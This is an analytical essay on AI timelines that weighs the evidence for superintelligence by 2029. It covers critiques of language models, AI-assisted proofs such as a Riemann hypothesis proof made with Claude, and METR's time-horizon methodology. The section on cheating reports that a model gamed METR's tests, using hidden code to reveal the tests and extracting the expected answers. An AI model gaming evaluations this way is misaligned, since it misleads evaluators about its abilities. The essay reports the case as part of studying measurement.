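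People with short timelines can reply that progress on well-specified tasks may be enough. Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could soon make AI systems much faster and more efficient, because those gains are easy to verify, and more efficient algorithms are a large part of what the feedback loop needs. He doubts that the loop would also produce creativity, which he considers the clearest example of something nobody can verify. Amodei expects skills to generalise from verifiable tasks to the rest. Neither has shown that he is right.

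### A faster pace need not keep rising

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace doubles and stays there, superintelligence arrives five years after December 2026, at the end of 2031. For it to arrive by the end of 2029, progress would have to average more than three times the old pace. METR's central estimate would therefore not be enough, and the speed-up would have to keep growing.

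Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier. He accepts that self-improvement is real but doesn't think it leads to a fast takeoff. Two economists at METR think an acceleration could fizzle out for lack of experiments or computing power, among other reasons. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

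Both camps can quote that sentence, which states that the evidence doesn't exclude an explosion but not that one is likely. METR's Anthropic report goes slightly beyond that, since according to Mowshowitz it found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard the evaluators looked for them or how much research could speed up before hitting one.

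### Evidence that cannot yet decide

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest official assessment, takes a similar position. It drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. The report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, states that progress in the years to 2030 could slow or plateau because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically".

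The report also uses four scenarios based on OECD analysis, which Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, summarises. In the slowest, capabilities plateau and AI stays unreliable. In the next, AI systems are useful assistants but still learn poorly and struggle to act on their own. In the third, they are expert collaborators that do professional tasks with high autonomy. In the fastest, they match or surpass human cognitive performance in remote work and can pursue broad strategic goals on their own, which still falls short of superintelligence. Experts find all four scenarios plausible, but that doesn't mean they are equally likely.

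The report appeared in February 2026, and part of its range already looks dated. According to *AI impact summit safety report*, a news article about it, the experts predicted that if the pace held, AI would be able to complete well-scoped software tasks that take engineers several days by 2030. Later in 2026 Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best models could already handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a working week, in a chart that Naam reproduces. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index and did not measure it directly. If he is roughly right, AI has reached the level the experts predicted for 2030 on well-specified software work about three years early.

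Even people with short timelines, such as Christiano and Cotra (in *Mother Jones*), have reservations about the evidence. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says METR's report may be the scariest she has read about AI. She adds that METR itself thinks readers depend too much on its judgement.

### "Not shown" and "shown to be false"

Missing evidence counts more strongly against a claim when the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun at some company, and public data show no sign of it. Assuming no false alarms, the probability falls to about 4% if such data would reveal a real acceleration nine times out of ten, but only to 26% if secrecy means that outsiders would notice just two times out of ten. AI companies withhold much of the relevant data, so the public record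 is closer to the second case.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027, so the fact that companies still needed them in 2026 is not evidence against its forecast. It would be evidence against the forecast if companies still needed them at the end of 2027. Until then, it is fair to say that nobody has shown that superintelligence is near, but claiming that it is not near would require further evidence.

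People with short timelines add that conclusive evidence may come too late to be useful. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and if progress there is twice as fast as before, the company advanced as far in that time as it once did in 22 weeks. Rodriguez argues that each new model would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next. These are good reasons to prepare early, but they don't make superintelligence more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They would rather have governments reduce the uncertainty and build resilience.

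### What each view has to predict for 2027

When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". Narayanan has since predicted, more precisely, that there will be no sudden change as the share of research tasks that AI can do approaches 100%, because people will still be needed between the tasks. Naam's thesis implies that time horizons on real work will keep falling further behind those projected from benchmarks.

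A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI and kept up its pace would therefore be strong evidence against the slow view. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. New benchmark records would not count against them, since they expect capabilities to keep rising. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, that would support them only a little, because people who expect one in 2030 predict the same.

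People who are undecided should expect to change their minds a great deal, without knowing in which direction, if AI companies publish enough to settle the matter. Someone who gives a 40% chance that a company will fully automate AI research in 2027 should then end that year close to 0% or 100%. If they still say 40% after a year of detailed data, they are probably reluctant to judge. But the estimate could stay at 40%, however fast AI is improving, if the companies keep redacting the relevant data.

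## The case that current methods cannot produce general intelligence

Some researchers think language models lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and that more training of the same kind will not supply it. If they are right, superintelligence will require a new method, no matter how steeply test scores rise.

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network processes trillions of words of text and predicts each next *token* (a word or part of a word). The training program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and code, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The finished model can write thousands of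 tokens of intermediate working before it answers, and can run software tools along the way. Its weights normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps what it learns during use only as text, in the conversation or in saved notes.

### Planning with a model of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the part missing from current systems is a *world model*, a component that predicts the results of a system's actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that generates several courses of action, predicts the result of each and picks the best. Its predictions would be abstract and leave out irrelevant detail, just as a driver has to foresee that the car ahead will brake but not how each leaf beside the road will move. LeCun doubts that training a system to predict text can teach it to make predictions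 of this kind.

He has also argued that long outputs must go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the answer never recovers once that happens. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof was 17 million lines of code. By LeCun's formula, if each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless result would have been about 1 in 24 million. Yet the code compiles without errors, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formula is correct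 if answers never recover from an error, but they can recover when a checker can reject a bad step and the model can try again. LeCun's argument still supports a weaker claim, that errors accumulate where neither the model nor its tools can detect them.

One of LeCun's concrete predictions has also failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answer such questions easily. His comparison with human learners has held up better. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers of self-driving cars have needed millions of miles of data. But a system could be clumsy in the physical world and still count as a superintelligence if it excelled at intellectual work.

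### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. It saw only even numbers in training, which end in 0, and when given 1111 it tended to answer 1110. A person would infer the rule "copy the input", but the network had learned a pattern that held only for the examples it had seen. Marcus expects larger networks to fail in the same way, but on inputs less like their training examples. He recommends combining them with symbolic programs, which apply rules exactly.

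He saw support for this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Accuracy collapsed to zero as the number of disks grew, even when the researchers supplied the algorithm. Critics replied that the test caused part of the collapse. Solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767, more than the models had room to write. A model that is allowed to write a short program instead can solve the puzzle at any size.

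Marcus can fairly count that reply in his favour, since a language model that runs programs is a hybrid of the kind he recommends, as is Claude working with a proof checker. But companies already build these hybrids, so his argument is then much weaker evidence about how far off general intelligence is. It still has force in work that has no symbolic checker, where Narayanan's team found that reliability had improved far more slowly than accuracy. Writing may be an example. In the week after the Riemann announcement, Mowshowitz called AI systems "remarkably bad" at it, although his round-up also quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks praising the prose of Google's new Gemini Neon.

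### Learning a new skill from little experience

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at any one task, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would handle the next task. His tests therefore use puzzles that people find easy and that should be new to models.

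The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark appeared in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. For every task, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts. At launch, non-reasoning language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%.

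ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can complete all the games. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that works out the rules scores higher than one that relies on trial and error. No frontier model reached 1% at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

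Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model can see of its earlier moves. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats that score as the one to use when comparing models. The higher score comes from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

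So 37 points depended on how the system kept track of what it had already seen and done. If OpenAI's features work equally well on unrelated tasks, the Standard score understates what the complete system can do, and the supposed gap in reasoning was largely a gap in memory. If the features are better suited to this kind of game, the engineers deserve some of the credit for the higher score. Running the same adapter unchanged on tasks that ARC Prize designs later would help distinguish between these explanations. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

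The view that current models cannot adapt to unfamiliar puzzles has lost most of its support. Chollet's deeper point about learning efficiency is harder to test, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes during the game but not its earlier training, which could have included thousands of similar games. A 13-year-old has typically heard or read fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Counting what children see and what they inherit from evolution would narrow this gap, but nobody knows by how much.

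### Mathematics as a test of originality

Many critics also expected language models to recombine what people had written without discovering anything important. Mathematics is a good test of this because the training data contains no solution to an open problem, and others can check a proposed solution.

High scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath show research-level skill but don't settle whether models can find something new, because the mathematicians who wrote its problems already knew the answers. The best score on the benchmark's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

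AI models began to solve open problems in the same year. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the result concerns a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

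OpenAI formulated that result fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes the forced Navier–Stokes result in its list of formalised theorems, alongside the Kepler conjecture, which Hales proved.

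The evidence for OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts is more uneven. About 45% came with some Lean code and roughly 400 had none, and three of those without it have since been removed from OpenAI's collection because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) from Xena, a blog about formal mathematics. Xena also warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that by 12 November nobody had systematically applied them to this release. A file can compile and still prove a different theorem from the one in its title. The release is therefore good evidence that AI can produce research mathematics in bulk, but not all 722 manuscripts are verified discoveries.

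The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies tight limits on how unevenly the primes are spread, has had much closer scrutiny. On 21 November, a day after Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it passed all the tests Xena had proposed. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several kernels accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false one.

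Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found the same, and his checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. Both used Claude Code to run the checks, but the verdict comes from fixed programs that anyone can rerun.

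No one has verified the proof by reading and understanding it. Anthropic staff used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed Rubinstein's checks. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* notes that no mathematician had read it through. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. These gaps limit what people can learn from the proof more than they cast doubt on its correctness.

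### How original the Riemann proof was

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting. Stepanov counted the points on a curve by constructing a function with a high-order zero at each one. If such a function has at most *d* zeros, counting each as many times as its order, and each point accounts for *m* of them, there can be at most *d/m* points. Finding the order of a zero involves something like taking derivatives, and mathematicians had no good equivalent for whole numbers.

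*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which credits both him and Claude. Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a toy problem and guided the work to the right analogous setting. The two then looked at chaining together operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of the missing multiplicity. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

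Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the human partner and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. An AI system that needs skilled human guidance has not automated research. But Claude supplied steps that its partner did not have, which contradicts the view that models can't contribute anything important and new, even though a person chose the direction.

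A defender could still call the proof a recombination of known mathematics. ITHome reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that Lean's library lacked. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and this one looks more like the second. But if recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a system that can only recombine known mathematics is not very limited.

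The proof is weaker evidence that the ability extends beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. But *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Learning on the job

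Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that models lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training. A model that is told a fact in one conversation can't use it in the next unless software saves the fact and shows it to the model again. Patel has made the same argument by comparing this to a saxophone teacher whose students each play once and leave. After each attempt, the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

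If this view is right, a model will be impressive on its first day in a job and hardly better after six months. The Riemann project lasted about six weeks, by Alpöge's timeline, which shows that an AI system can contribute to work lasting much longer than one conversation. But mathematics suits written memory unusually well. A lemma proved in Lean in the first week is still available, exact and complete, in the sixth. A new employee's sense of which colleague to trust, or which experiment is likely to waste a month, is much harder to write down.

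Continual learning and sample efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, are therefore among the stronger remaining objections. Companies can partly work around both by recording the work of thousands of copies of a model and training the next model on it. Every copy then benefits at once, which is impossible in a human workforce. This still requires enough examples and a way to tell good work from bad. It would help least in a new research field, where there are few examples and it may take years to find out which ideas were good.

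### Whether people have to invent the missing part

Even if critics are right about what current methods lack, that doesn't rule out superintelligence by the end of 2029, because the methods can change. LeCun's 2022 criticism was aimed at systems that mostly predicted text. Companies have since added reinforcement learning on long reasoning and made the systems much better at using tools. Critics can say these changes prove that prediction alone was not enough, while their opponents can point out that the changes took only a few years and kept the language model at the centre.

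Karpathy expects researchers to solve the problems he lists, so his disagreement with the short forecasts is mostly about time. If one more invention is necessary, and such inventions arrive at random, once every five years on average, the chance of getting one in the three years to the end of 2029 is about 45%. If AI doubles the pace of this research, the chance rises to about 70%. If two separate inventions are necessary, each arriving at the original rate, the chance of getting both is about 20%. Nobody knows the true rates, but the example shows why a missing ability can justify a later forecast without justifying confidence that the short forecasts are wrong.

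METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and the search for a new learning method is only partly well specified. Sample efficiency is the easier target because researchers can train small models on a fixed amount of data and score the results automatically, although a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Continual learning is slower to study because directly testing whether an agent keeps improving over six months in a job takes six months, even if an AI system can quickly propose the next idea.

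## What the growing length of AI tasks shows

The best-known evidence that AI systems are taking on longer work is METR's time-horizon chart. It plots each model's release date against the length of the tasks the model can complete, which has grown from a few minutes to about a working week in under four years. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate. Its value depends on the choice of tasks, the people who attempted them and the curve that METR fits.

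### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that AI agents get. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts their average experience at about five years. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

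METR then gives the same tasks to a model, using a harness that lets it run commands and see their output. This agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The time the agent takes doesn't affect the result, although agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

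log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task of length *t*, and α and β are fitted to the model's successes and failures. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

A 50% horizon doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably on all of them. In practice models do some of each, so a second attempt at a failed task often fails too. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if the runs were independent.

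### What one curve implies about other lengths

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over the 2.37 doublings from 3.1 to 16 hours, so β is about 0.59 per doubling.

The curve gives a success rate of about 32% on a 40-hour task, which is 1.32 doublings beyond 16 hours. A 99% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, which puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. Both numbers are illustrations, since they fall outside the range where the fit is reliable. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and it does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task in every hundred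 would limit even a perfect agent to a 99% success rate.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart does not address reliability at all. A model with a 50% chance of completing a two-day project may be almost fully reliable only on tasks of a few minutes, which supports his point about the level of reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the 99% horizon to do the same. If the 99% horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 4 minutes to a working day in a little over two years.

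The shape of the curve also matters. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve, which assumes the same chance of failure in every hour of a task, as LeCun's formula does for every token. Under this assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have about a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour.

| Task length | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
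|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 18% |
| 2,000 hours | 1.7% | Practically zero |

If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 5.2 hours, but METR estimated 3.1 hours. The lower figure fits a failure rate that declines as tasks get longer. This may be because agents notice and correct their mistakes, which would make them more likely to complete projects lasting a year.

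But variation between tasks can produce the same curve. If a model has a low hourly failure rate on half of all tasks and a high one on the rest, nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the tasks with the low rate. The average failure rate then seems to fall with length, even if the model never recovers from an error. A year-long project probably includes some work the model is bad at, so if variation produces the curve, the curve would overstate the model's chances. GPT-5 consistently succeeds on some tasks and fails on others, which suggests that variation explains at least part of the shape.

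### From minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

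| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

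The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

The estimated rate of growth depends on where the trend starts. The horizon doubled every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024. Epoch AI's finding that progress moved to a faster steady pace supports a later start, but that leaves fewer models to estimate the rate from.

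Estimated horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days.

In November METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

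*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the most specific figures, which come from The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is plausible because it equals about 110 days, which is between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days.

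If the new horizons are comparable with the old ones, growth has clearly exceeded the long-run trend, which counts against forecasts that assumed the old rate would continue. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated early in 2026 that the 2019–2025 rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, or about half a working week.

### Extending the trend to a year of work

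A working year has about 2,000 hours, 50 times as many as a working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, and models would reach year-long tasks in July 2028, within the period of the near-term claim. At the older rate of about seven months per doubling, it would take about 40 months from the same starting point, which moves the date to March 2030, just outside that period.

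Requiring more reliability also has a large effect. If the 80% horizon stays about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, reaching 80% success on year-long tasks will take another 2.4 doublings. That moves the date to April 2029 at the faster rate and to mid-2031 at the slower rate.

These calculations also assume that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and comparing it with the time the task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

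Outside that flat region, the relationship was close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but the data stopped at about 30 hours. Longer tasks might include another flat stretch, where horizons would grow quickly without much gain in ability, or a steep one, where they would grow slowly. METR's standard curve assumes a straight line, so it cannot show either.

A model with a one-year horizon would not necessarily be a superintelligence. METR bases the length of a task on how long it would take a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge, and someone familiar with the project might need much less time. Each task has to be hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. The scale also cannot extend to superintelligence, because a task that no human can complete has no human completion time. If an AI system became far better than any person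 at research, METR might not be able to express the difference in hours.

### How well METR knows the human times

METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks because it had no valid timings, for example when too few people succeeded. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the human sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards the researchers' own peers.

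Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the level of the trend much more than its speed. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date for year-long tasks by about four months at the faster rate.

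Some of the errors partly cancel out. METR leaves out the time spent by people who fail a task, and counting their attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR also thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires don't know the context, and this would make the horizons too long.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse for the forecasts. If METR is right about one-hour tasks, but tasks it estimates at 40 hours really take 20, the increase in length is 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, and the true doubling time is 23% longer. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did, and asked METR for the data. The November update added longer tasks, so errors of this kind now matter more.

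### When models cheat on the test

Models can also pass without doing the task. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June it detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

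METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 runs on tasks near its 50% time horizon, and it succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 60% if they count as successes. If success falls with task length as slowly as it does for Mythos Preview, the difference between 40% and 60% changes the time horizon by a factor of 2.6.

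None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure understates its ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success treats skill at finding bugs as skill at the task. Leaving it out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve honestly and tasks it could not.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. Undetected cheating would make the estimated time horizons too long, and would make their growth look too fast if cheating by newer models is harder to detect. METR thinks the prompts and other features of the test can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could find different cheating rates for the same model.

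### What the agents' work costs

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent is cheaper than a person for the same work. METR has therefore proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500.

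Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, which would have taken a person 16 to 24 hours. That roughly matches a time horizon of about a day. But with $10,000, people would have made an improvement of about 4%. METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from zero to $3,300.

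This result comes from one contest, which used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and the figure for human costs is very uncertain. It still matters for the feedback loop, because a company gains little by automating a research task that its staff can do for less. AI could soon cost less than staff if models become cheaper or waste less money on failed ideas.

### A broader index without hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and choose the values that best fit the known scores *s*:

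log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

Psychologists use similar formulas, known as item-response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. If models A and B took one benchmark, and models B and C took another, the index can compare A with C. It can also keep measuring progress after models reach the top of an old benchmark, as long as harder ones overlap with it. But Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is harder to interpret than a number of hours.

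The size of a point on Epoch AI's scale is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. If it had set GPT-5 at 170, the same progress would be 28 points a year. On either scale, the estimated yearly gain is 70% of the distance between the two models. Nobody knows where superintelligence would be on the scale, so the slope cannot be used to estimate how many years away it is.

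Comparing two slopes on the same scale makes more sense. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure, though over a shorter period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Even these ratios assume that a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down.

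The ECI's roughly linear rise since 2024 is consistent with the exponential growth in time horizons, and both may reflect the same progress. Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor, and each doubling of METR's time horizon also multiplies them by a fixed factor. Nguyen and Fithian used a similar formula to estimate the ability of the models in METR's data, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons.

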